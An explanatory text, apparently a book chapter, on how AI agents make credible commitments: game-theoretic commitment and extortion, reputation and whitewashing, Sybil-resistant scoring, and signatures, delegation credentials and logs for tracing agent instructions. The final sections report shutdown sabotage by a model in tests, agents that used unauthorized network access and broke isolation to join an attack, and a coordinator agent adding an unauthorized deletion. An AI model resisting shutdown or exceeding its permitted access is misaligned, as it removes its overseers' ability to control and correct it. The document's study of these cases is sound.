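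Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if more successful agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximizers took over. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The calculation compared only three sets of instructions, so it does not rule out that an agent could do better with another program.

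### Binding oneself by mistake

A commitment that keeps a sender from giving in to temptation also keeps it from changing its mind for good reason. Suppose a sender in the joint-task game has staked 8 on joining and then discovers that the merge will damage its data, which lowers its payoff by 5. If the other agent joins, the sender gets 4 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. With a stake of 2, it would get 6 by staying out, so it would cancel. A sender that is unsure of its information therefore has a reason to stake no more than it needs to.

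Renegotiation can limit the damage. If the two agents cancel the merge together and return the deposit, each gets 7. The sender gains 3 and the receiver loses 2, so both are better off if the sender pays the receiver between 2 and 3. If the merge would damage both agents' data, the receiver has a reason to agree without being paid. This works only if the escrow program allows cancellation by agreement and the sender discovers the problem in time.

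Renegotiation is much harder to combine with threats. Once a threat has failed to deter its target, both sides would prefer that the sender not carry it out. Schelling warns that any loophole the target can see beforehand makes the threat less credible. So a way out that protects the sender from its own mistakes also gives the target a reason to ignore the threat.

### Extortion and the race to commit first

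The devices that make a sender trustworthy can also make it dangerous. An agent that can bind itself to crash both jobs unless the other agent gives way can demand almost anything that would harm the other less than a crash. Schelling advises potential victims to become visibly unable to comply before anyone makes the threat. A secret ballot protects a voter from coercion because he cannot prove how he voted. An agent that cannot make payments on its own authority is similarly protected if would-be extortionists know about this limit.

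Being able to read the other side's commitment can be a weakness. Suppose A submits a program that reads B's program and then makes the best reply to it. B can submit one that always claims the computing block. Claiming it too would cause a crash, so A's program gives way, and B gets 7 while A gets 2. A would have been safer with a program that could not read B's, if B knew this. Schelling makes the same point about letters, where the party known to be unable to receive messages has the advantage because no message can deter it from committing itself.

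If the first to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. When people there bargain face to face, the first to make such an offer wins. But if they bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then they can't make a deal.

The computing example shows how much agents can lose in such a race. Suppose both agents rush to bind themselves to claiming the block, and let *r* be the probability that they do so at the same moment and crash. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first, and the average payoff is 4.5. Rushing then yields 4.5(1 − *r*) on average, while waiting for the other agent to commit yields 2, so rushing is better as long as *r* is below 5/9. At *r* = 0.5, both agents will rush, although each gets only 2.25 on average, half of what a coin toss would give them. Schelling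 notes that people may hold back if they recognize the danger of committing at the same time, but in this example holding back is better only if the probability of a crash exceeds 5/9.

### Improving the outcome without settling who would have won

The two agents could avoid the race by jointly committing to a coin toss. But if each expects to win it, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. An agent may also exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose to sidestep this disagreement with a commitment called a safe Pareto improvement. However the players would have played the original game, the commitment leaves none of them worse off, and it leaves at least one better off in some outcomes.

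In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two players can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They also commit in advance to an action for each combination of choices. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

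| What they wrote | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare (5/12) or both swerve (7/12) |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and receives 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and receives 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic problem as before, but every payoff except the winner's 5 is higher. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will play the new game as they would the old one. If so, even a player who is sure of winning has no reason to refuse. The assumption is plausible for players that care only about their average payoff, but people or LLM agents might dare more often when the payoff for a crash is −2 instead of −9. And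 if both would have dared in the original game, they still crash with probability 5/12.

The method cannot help with the computing block, even if the agents can pay each other. When both give way, they already get the highest possible total of 12, so each agent's payoff of 6 has to stay the same. A new game with the same strategic structure has to scale every payoff's distance from 6 by the same factor. Stretching the distances would reduce the loser's payoff of 2 and shrinking them would reduce the winner's payoff of 7, so only the original game is possible.

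Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose that the players sell an outside party a security whose payout depends on what the players wrote. This makes an improvement possible in almost any game where the total payoff can vary, including the contest for the computing block. The outside party would need some assurance that the two agents had not agreed beforehand on what to write.

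## Why does reputation need an identity that is costly to replace?

An agent with no money to deposit and no code that others can read can still lose their business if it breaks its word. That risk restrains the agent only while it has to keep its name, so reputation works better when a new name is difficult or expensive to get.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose an agent earns 3 a round by coordinating projects for clients that trust it. In any round it can break its word and earn 5 instead, but then nobody deals with it again. Always keeping its word is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). The agent therefore keeps its word if

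3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which means that δ must be at least 0.4.

Now suppose the agent can whitewash, meaning that it returns under a new name that clients trust as readily as the old one. It can then break its word in every round and earn 5 each time, which is more than the 3 it would earn by keeping its word, however patient it is (that is, at any value of δ).

Clients can respond by making every new name wait one round without pay. A trusted agent that repeatedly cheats and changes its name then earns 5 only every other round, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). The table compares a trusted agent's expected earnings from each course of action.

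| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep its word | 30 | 6 |
| Cheat once, and nobody trusts it again | 5 | 5 |
| Keep cheating, with a new name at once | 50 | 10 |
| Keep cheating, with one unpaid round per new name | 26.3 | 6.7 |
| Keep cheating, with two unpaid rounds per new name | 18.5 | 5.7 |

A one-round wait keeps the agent honest if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5 the wait must be at least two rounds, and below 0.4 no wait is long enough.

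Honest newcomers have to wait too, because clients cannot tell them from cheats who have changed their names. Each newcomer loses 3 during a one-round wait, which reduces the value of entering the market from 30 to 27 at δ = 0.9. An agent that expects to leave sooner loses a larger share of that value, which falls from 9 to 6 at δ = 2/3. If newcomers are idle during the wait, no one else gains what they lose.

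### How many others must know the record

In this example, every client hears about a breach, but not all of them need to if the agent is patient. At δ = 0.9, the agent has so much future business to lose that it would keep its word even if only one breach in thirteen became known.

The requirement is stricter when agents keep meeting new partners who may know nothing about them. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this problem in the 1990s under the name of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps others and third parties reward it for doing so. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the partner, and that agents help everyone except partners they know to have refused help to others. Let *q* be the probability that an agent knows its partner's record. In a population of such agents, one that helps gives and receives in equal measure, so it gets *b* − *c* per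 round. One that never helps saves the cost, but only partners who do not know its record will help it, so it gets (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping pays better if

*q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4, reputation can sustain cooperation only if an agent has more than a 25% chance of knowing its partner's record. This simple version assumes that records are accurate and that nobody mistakes a justified refusal to help a known cheat for selfishness.

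Even when everyone can consult perfect records, an agent can escape its past by adopting a new name. The new name has no record, so *q* is zero for that agent. *A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks* lists this tactic, called whitewashing, among the weaknesses of reputation systems, along with slander and Sybil attacks, in which one actor runs many identities that pass for separate agents.

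### Senders that earn trust in order to spend it

The cases so far assume that the receiver knows what the sender stands to gain. In practice, the receiver may not know whether the sender is friendly or hostile, and the sender's record can help it find out. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models receivers that are uncertain about a sender's motives and can learn about them only from what the sender does. A sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This allows long-term arrangements to work without binding contracts, but it also gives a hostile sender a reason to behave well for a while. Sobel describes when the sender then benefits from exploiting its reputation.

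For example, suppose an agent reports whether a computing cluster is free, first for a small job today and then for a large one tomorrow. Half of these agents are friendly and always tell the truth, and the other half are hostile. A hostile agent gains 1 if it lies successfully today and 10 if it lies successfully tomorrow, but nobody will believe it tomorrow if it lies today. It therefore tells the truth today as long as δ, the weight it gives to tomorrow's gains relative to today's, is above 0.1.

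If every hostile agent reasons this way, a true report about the small job is no evidence of good will, and the receiver should still put the chance that the agent is friendly at 50%. Suppose instead that 40% of hostile agents lie about the small job. A true report then raises the chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. A clean record is evidence of good will only to the extent that hostile agents would have lied in the same situations. Even a thousand honest reports about small jobs may therefore be weak evidence of how a sender will behave when the job is large.

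The end of a relationship poses the same problem, as when Yellow betrayed Blue on the winning turn of the Risk game.

### What cheap names cost everyone

Making newcomers wait protects clients but harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask whether a community can avoid this harm. In their model, many players play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

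If players cannot change their names, they can follow a simple rule: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. This gives full cooperation, and newcomers get the same treatment as everybody else. If players can change names freely, the rule fails, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

Players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good after a single defection by anyone. In theory, this also gives full cooperation without any distrust of newcomers. But one player who defected out of malice, or by pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone, and Friedman and Resnick remark that somebody would surely defect for fun.

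Their more robust solution is for newcomers to pay their dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects. Veterans do not have to do this every time. A player who cheats gains 1 and has a probability of 1 − α of still being there in the next round, when it has to start again as a newcomer. If newcomers always paid dues, being a newcomer in that round would be worse than being a veteran by 2 − α. Newcomers therefore have to pay in only a fraction

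1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

of their meetings with veterans. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 58%.

The dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), because a newcomer loses 2 when a veteran defects and the veteran gains only 1. The average is 0.947 at α = 0.1, a loss of about 5%, and 0.889 at α = 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. In any equilibrium, newcomers must be worse off than veterans by enough to keep cheats from returning, and the least wasteful way is to give veterans much of what newcomers lose. An idle waiting period is less efficient because veterans gain nothing from it.

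A loss of 5% is small, but dues can take forms that the model does not include. Friedman and Resnick quote a report about an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. Many of the babies were critically ill or had died. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they were parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

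### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

A community can also charge for each new name. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9, a fee of 2.3 would be enough to keep the coordinating agent honest. Someone else receives the fee, so the money isn't wasted. Clients can also trust newcomers from the first round.

But the same fee for a new name has to deter both rich and poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, one unit of money matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a rich one, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating once is worth 100 units of money to a rich player, who has a 90% chance of staying on and having to buy a new name, so the fee must be at least 111 units to deter it. A poor player can expect to gain at most 10 units from its whole stay, so it will not pay. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a large company could exclude every agent run by a student.

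Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. Players can still use ordinary names, but everyone distrusts those names, so using the special identifier amounts to a commitment not to change it. The identifier need not reveal who the player is. In a paper version of the procedure, the player writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the envelope with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has never asked before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She then opens the returned envelope and shows the letter to the community. The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature.

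Ford and Strauss argue that accountability online usually fails because users can dispose of their identities, not because they are anonymous. They suggest "pseudonym parties", social gatherings where each person who attends in person gets one virtual identity. An AI agent cannot attend, so such a scheme would have to give the identity to the agent's principal and count all of the principal's agents under it. Otherwise a company could escape its existing agents' record by using a new agent.

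### What buyers pay for a record

Users of the auction site eBay can easily replace their names. They can carry their feedback over to a new name, but Friedman and Resnick point out that they can also leave it behind by registering again with a different email address. Even so, users go to some trouble to collect positive comments and avoid negative ones.

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what those comments were worth. An established seller of vintage postcards sold matched batches under his usual name and under new names created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the same person supplied the goods in both cases, better cards or faster shipping cannot explain the difference, as they could in a comparison between different sellers.

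The premium is large enough to matter to a seller who plans to stay. But a seller who took the money for one batch and sent nothing would have to make more than twelve further sales without the premium to lose as much as he gained. If he planned to sell only ten more batches, losing the premium would not be enough to deter him. It is also hard to generalize from one seller of inexpensive goods, and a real cheat would risk other penalties, such as losing his account.

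A second experiment compared new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative comments made no difference to what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers already expected so little from new sellers that the complaints didn't lower their expectations. If so, a new seller has little to lose by cheating early on, and his reputation gives him a reason to be honest only after he has built it up.

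### One actor behind many names

A whitewasher uses one name after another, but an actor can also use many at the same time. A receiver that asks ten agents whether a supplier is reliable may then be asking the supplier ten times. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examines whether participants in a network can prevent this without an authority that vouches for who is who. They can tell that two names belong to different actors only by setting tasks that one actor could not do alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles at once. Douceur shows that such tests have severe limits:

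- The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass. An actor with 100 times its computing power can therefore pass as 100 participants.
- If a receiver tests names one after another, an actor can use the same computer for every test and get any number of names accepted.
- If a receiver also accepts names that others vouch for, an actor with enough accepted names can vouch for as many new ones as it likes.

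Even an actor with very little computing power can exploit vouching if participants run their tests at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants, and each accepts any name that ten others have tested. The actor can present one name to the first ten participants, another to the next ten, and so on. It will then have 100 names that everyone accepts.

Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all names at the same time. Some systems seem to manage without a central authority but depend on one indirectly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organization that assigns those addresses, and a change in how it assigns them can undermine the network's security.

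Puzzles and fees can still deter whitewashers despite these results, as long as a new name costs more than a whitewasher gains by using it. Setting a high enough cost is harder when names serve as witnesses, because an actor can buy a hundred names once and use them to influence thousands of decisions.

### Which scores can fake names inflate?

Receivers often rely on a reputation function, which calculates a score for each name from the record of who has rated whom. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no symmetric function can withstand fake names. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which participant has which name.

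A symmetric reputation function scores participants only by the pattern of ratings among them, so an attacker can exploit it by copying that pattern. The attacker creates a fake name, or Sybil, for every participant in the network and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do. One fake then occupies the same position as the most trusted participant, and the function has to give it the same score. To avoid this, the function has to start from particular participants, such as the receiver. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, likewise treats scores that can differ between receivers as a necessary condition for resisting Sybils.

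One suitable function treats trust as flowing from the receiver along chains of ratings. Each rating can carry only a limited amount, and a stranger's score is the most trust that can reach that stranger. Suppose the ratings that honest agents have given an attacker can carry 3 units in total. The attacker can create 100 names and use them to rate each other highly, but none can score above 3 because any trust they receive must first pass through the honest agents' ratings.

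This does not stop the attacker from having 100 names with a score of 3 each. If the receiver adds up their votes, it also needs to limit the total trust that can reach the voters. An honest newcomer that nobody in the receiver's network has rated gets a score of zero, so protection against cheats again puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

### EigenTrust and the peers it starts from

Some systems give each participant a single score that everyone uses. One is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks in which malicious participants, or peers, were spreading fake files. It works as follows:

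1. Each peer rates every other peer by counting the good files it has received from it and subtracting the bad ones. Negative totals become zero.
2. Each peer divides its ratings by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Let *c*(i, j) be the resulting rating that peer i gives peer j. Peers cannot gain influence by rating everyone highly.
3. The algorithm weights each rating by the score of the peer that gave it. It also reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for a few peers that the designers trust from the outset. The score of peer j is

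   *t*(j) = (1 − *a*) · Σ *c*(i, j) · *t*(i) + *a* · *p*(j),

   where the sum runs over all peers i, and *p*(j) is peer j's share of the reserved trust.
4. Since each score depends on the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

Suppose A and B are honest peers, while X and Y belong to one attacker. A gives its whole rating to B. B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to X, which has sent it a few good files. X and Y rate only each other. The table shows the scores without reserved trust, and then with a fifth of all trust reserved for one peer.

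| | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved trust | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A fifth reserved for A | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| A fifth reserved for X | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without reserved trust, a little trust passes from B to X at every step and none comes back, so the attacker ends up with all of it. Reserving trust for A keeps the attacker's total at 0.26. That total would not change if the attacker replaced Y with a thousand fake peers, because it depends only on how much trust honest peers pass to the attacker's group. But if the attacker gets X chosen as the pre-trusted peer, the attacker ends up with all the trust. EigenTrust therefore still needs the kind of authority Douceur describes, though only to vouch for a few peers.

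In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the algorithm significantly reduced the number of fake files on the network. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that it works very well against three kinds of attack by groups of malicious peers, but poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious peer. In such an attack, some peers can share good files and give high ratings to others that share bad ones. The peers sharing good files do nothing to lower their own scores. Sobel's hostile sender had to sacrifice its reputation to profit from it, whereas this attacker can build trust under one identity and exploit it through another.

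### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

Clients give more work and larger payments to an agent with a good record, so it also has more to steal. The example at the start of this section leaves this out, because the agent could gain 5 by cheating however well known it was. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when this larger temptation makes a reputable agent less trustworthy. The paper is about markets in which AI agents sell services over a blockchain and can register new identities cheaply, but its model applies to anyone who can abandon a name. The model treats an agent and whoever controls it as a single decision-maker, which avoids the question of whether an LLM agent itself cares about lost business.

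The model represents reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The score, F, measures how good an agent's ratings are. The maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports them, since a perfect score from three clients is weaker evidence than one from three thousand. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In the paper's simulations, *v* is the square root of the product of F and M, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.04 attracts a fifth of the maximum business.

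In each round, an honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business and decides how much effort to put into its work. Effort is costly but improves its future score. Alternatively, it can steal a share θ of the business in its hands, pay a fixed cost to re-enter the market and start again with a poor record. A better reputation raises the value of both options. To find out which rises faster, Gatta and colleagues consider the case in which a reputation changes very slowly. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

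θ > *f*/(1 − δ).

This compares θ, the gain from stealing from a unit of business once, with *f*/(1 − δ), the value of earning fees on it forever. The earlier example compared 5 with 3/(1 − δ) in the same way. If an agent gains more per unit by stealing, only the fixed cost of re-entry can keep it honest, and this cost does not grow with its business.

The paper's simulations use a fee of 0.06, a stealable share of 0.7 and a re-entry cost of 0.05, and a new identity starts with 1% of the maximum business. At δ = 0.9, the fees on a unit of business are worth 0.6 in total, less than the 0.7 that the agent could steal. With these figures, in the limiting case where honest work does not change reputations, an agent stays honest while it has less than about 45% of the maximum business and steals once it has more. A client that picked the agent with the best record would therefore pick one that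 was about to cheat. At δ = 0.925, the fees are worth 0.8, more than the agent could steal, and the problem disappears.

The result depends on how much an agent can take at once, so clients can reduce the danger by entrusting it with less at a time, much as Schelling's donors give in instalments. When reputations change faster, the simple condition becomes less accurate, and in the simulations temptation rises with reputation in some ranges and falls in others. The paper has no data on real agents and assumes theft always affects the thief's reputation.

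### What a deposit adds and what it costs

Gatta and colleagues also let the market require a stake, proportional to the agent's business, that the agent forfeits if it steals. Unlike a fixed entry fee, this penalty grows with the temptation to steal. If each unit of staked money costs the agent 0.03 per round because it cannot use the money elsewhere, the figures above imply that a stake of about 8% of its business would keep it honest at every level of reputation. An agent that cared only about the current round would need a stake of about 61%. The prospect of future business therefore removes most of the need for a stake, even where it is not enough by itself to keep the agent honest.

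A stake also makes honest work less profitable. If tying up a unit of money costs more than 1 − δ per round, a larger stake can strengthen the temptation to steal for an agent that already has a lot of business. In the limiting case, this effect is never enough to make an otherwise honest agent steal, but only because the model assumes that the stake always costs less than the fees bring in. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when it costs more.

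Honest agents also work less hard when the stake is higher, because each extra unit of business earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses. Effort also falls as an agent's score rises, because further improvement brings in less additional business, and increases as the record matures, because a good score becomes more valuable.

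They find that forcing a thief to start again under a new name generally deters theft better than letting it keep its name with a lower score, which seems to count against persistent identities. This is because the model treats a theft under the same name as one bad rating, which it averages with the agent's earlier score. If the latest rating counts for 10%, a thief with a score of 0.9 drops only to 0.81, and its record remains as mature as before. A persistent name is therefore of little use if the record treats theft like a minor failure, such as a late delivery.

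A bad record can never harm a sender more than replacing its name would. If a market instead marked the thief's name so prominently that nobody would deal with that name again, the thief would prefer to start again under a new one if it could.

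## How can a message be traced to someone who answers for it?

The risk of a bad record or a lost deposit restrains a sender only if others can establish what it sent. When an instruction passes through several agents, the last one may be able to identify only the agent that forwarded it, not the one that first sent it.

Suppose Dana manages the database project for both companies. She tells her assistant agent, "Get the customer databases merged this afternoon, but don't delete anything." The assistant passes the job to the coordinator, which writes to agent A, "Start the merge at noon and delete duplicate records. B will join you." A obeys, B never starts, and thousands of customer records disappear. Dana and the operators of the assistant and the coordinator blame one another.

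### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can help trace a message to its sender. A signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. To connect the key with a name, the receiver also needs a certificate from an organization it already trusts, stating whose key it is.

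| Step | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the assistant | Someone with control of Dana's key signed "don't delete anything" | Whether it was Dana |
| Assistant to the coordinator | Someone with control of the assistant's key signed the request | Which model wrote it, and whether Dana had asked for it |
| Coordinator to A | Someone with control of the coordinator's key signed the order to delete duplicates | Whether anyone had authorized the deletion, and whether B would join |

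The first gap widens when people lend their agents their own passwords and keys. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this lets an agent impersonate its user. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov says that a passkey or password alone cannot show whether a person or an agent approved something. His company sells face checks as a remedy, but his point holds for any secret an agent can use. Asking Dana to approve every step may not help. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

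At the second step, the assistant's operator could have replaced the model that morning without changing the key. Special hardware can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, a technique called attestation. This helps the receiver detect such a replacement, if the receiver trusts the hardware's maker. But attestation does not show whether the assistant was following Dana's instructions or ones that someone had hidden in a web page it read.

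At the third step, a signature stops the coordinator from plausibly denying that it sent the message "B will join you", though it doesn't make the message true. A needs this proof of who sent the message if it wants to complain.

Many agents present an API key or a bearer token instead of signing their messages. A service accepts either one from whoever has it. NIST points out that neither proves identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in files and logs. A safer method requires the agent to prove with each request that it also holds a private key, so a thief cannot use the token alone.

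### Showing who authorized an instruction

To show that Dana authorized the work, the agents need delegation credentials, which are signed grants of authority. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank lists what a grant should record, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The list includes the principal, the grantor, the agent that will act, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the agent may pass it on. In Dana's case, the grants might form this chain:

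| Grant | Signed by | Given to | Permits | Expires | May pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | Assistant | Read, write | 18:00 | Yes |
| 2 | Assistant | Coordinator | Read, write | 17:00 | Yes |
| 3 | Coordinator | A | Read, write, delete | 17:00 | No |

Before it acts, A can check the chain:

1. Every signature is valid, and the agent that received each grant signed the next one.
2. Every grant is still in force, and its holder was allowed to pass it on.
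3. No grant permits more than the one before it. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of permitted acts, A's real authority is only what they have in common, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃. That is to read and write.
4. Dana had the right to grant this authority in the first place.

The third check exposes the coordinator's addition, so A should refuse to delete anything. The database can run the same checks and block the deletion even if A is careless.

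The fourth check requires looking outside the chain. Eichholtzer assessed how well existing public infrastructure could be used to answer such questions for a government service. She rated it strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

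In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose a way to build such credentials. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses one token to identify the user, a second to identify the agent, and a third to delegate limited authority from the user to that agent. They also want to translate permissions from ordinary language into rules a computer can enforce. This translation can go wrong even when every signature is valid. For example, if A merges two entries for the same customer, Dana may or may not consider that a deletion.

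Ordinary OAuth tokens aren't enough to trace who is responsible for a message, because each works with a particular service. Chan and colleagues point out that these tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which aims to carry authorization along a chain of agents and narrow it as they delegate.

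### Agent identifiers and registries

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each agent instance, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own history, tools and memory. The ID would contain at least a unique identifier, protected by cryptography against impostors. It could also link to the responsible person or company and to certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how far it may act without approval. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, investigators could use its ID to trace the sub-agents' work back to it. Services could also use the ID to block that one agent.

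A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than other sites. It is also still an open question how a receiver can verify that a certificate belongs to the specific instance it is dealing with.

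ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, offers public registries instead. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a description of the agent and how to reach it. Clients leave feedback in the reputation registry, and independent checkers use the validation registry to record whether the agent did a piece of work correctly, for example after running it again. Anyone can register without giving a legal name, so the registries identify an agent and record its history but do not necessarily reveal who is responsible for it. They do not by themselves prevent one person from registering many agents. An owner can also transfer the token, so a buyer may acquire a good reputation it did not earn.

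### Logs that reveal changes

To find out where the order to delete came from, an investigator has to compare all three messages. But the coordinator's operator might alter its copy first. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The log computes a new fingerprint for each message mₙ from that message and the previous fingerprint:

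hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ).

If the operator changes the second message, the second fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. Anyone who kept a copy of a later fingerprint will notice. More elaborate logs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so A can verify that a message is in a log of a million by checking about 20 fingerprints.

But an operator that holds the only copy can rewrite the whole log. It can also show Dana and A different versions without being caught, unless the two compare fingerprints. A log also can't reveal a message that nobody entered.

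With a sound log, the investigator can see that "delete" first appears in the coordinator's order, but not why the coordinator added it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can verifiably log both their actions and their intent, though a log can preserve only a model's stated intent.

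### Withdrawing a key or a grant

Suppose Dana withdraws her first grant at 11:50. The two later grants depend on it, so A no longer has permission to start. But A will find out only if it rechecks all three grants just before noon.

Short-lived credentials reduce the danger because if each one lasts 15 minutes, A can continue for at most 15 minutes after Dana withdraws her permission. But a six-hour merge then needs 24 credentials in a row, and it stops if the service that issues them breaks down. Credentials that A can check offline avoid this problem, but A may then not learn that Dana has withdrawn one.

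Withdrawing authority also does not cancel a promise already made. If the coordinator promised A that B would join, Dana's change of mind does not release the coordinator from that promise.

Operators also need to be able to revoke stolen keys, but a dishonest operator can use this to disown a message it sent. The coordinator's operator could claim that a thief signed the order to delete. Suppose the log shows the order at 11:40 and the operator reports the theft at 15:00. The log shows that the order wasn't backdated after the report, but the key could still have been stolen before 11:40. The parties can agree beforehand that an operator answers for everything its key signs until it reports a theft. The operator then has good reason to guard the key and report theft quickly, although it will sometimes have to answer for messages that a thief signed.

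### Thin and thick identity

People may agree that the coordinator's key signed the order but disagree about who or what the key stands for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI system to a human principal. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

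In a story set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved one of the routes.

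Thin identity would let investigators trace an agent to whoever ran it. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. People who might be liable have little reason to help, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company.

They argue that thin identity is not enough, because principals often cannot predict or monitor what their agents will do. The law would then have to influence the agents directly, which requires knowing which agent to target. It is unclear whether penalties would work on AI agents, but receivers have a more immediate use for thick identity. A record of kept promises helps them predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent now using the name is the one that kept those promises.

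Suppose the coordinator has kept 200 promises:

- Its operator copies it, including its memory. If both copies inherit the record, the operator can use one to cheat and keep the other's name clean. If only the original inherits it, someone has to decide which of two identical programs is the original.
- The coordinator splits its work among five sub-agents, each with part of its memory and a different task. None of them is quite the agent that kept the promises.
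- It merges with an agent that has broken 50 promises. Adding up the two records says little about what the combined agent will do.
- The operator replaces the model, then the prompt, then the memory. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the original ones remain.

Behaviour may not resolve these cases, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals. When OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could count the instances. Biometric Update reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, and about 700 took part in the attack. Those figures do not show whether, in the thick sense, the 700 acted as one agent, several or hundreds.

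Some models may also treat their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when asked to let "the machine", rather than itself, be shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that this was their only copy. These results are suggestive but far from conclusive, because small changes in a prompt can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons.

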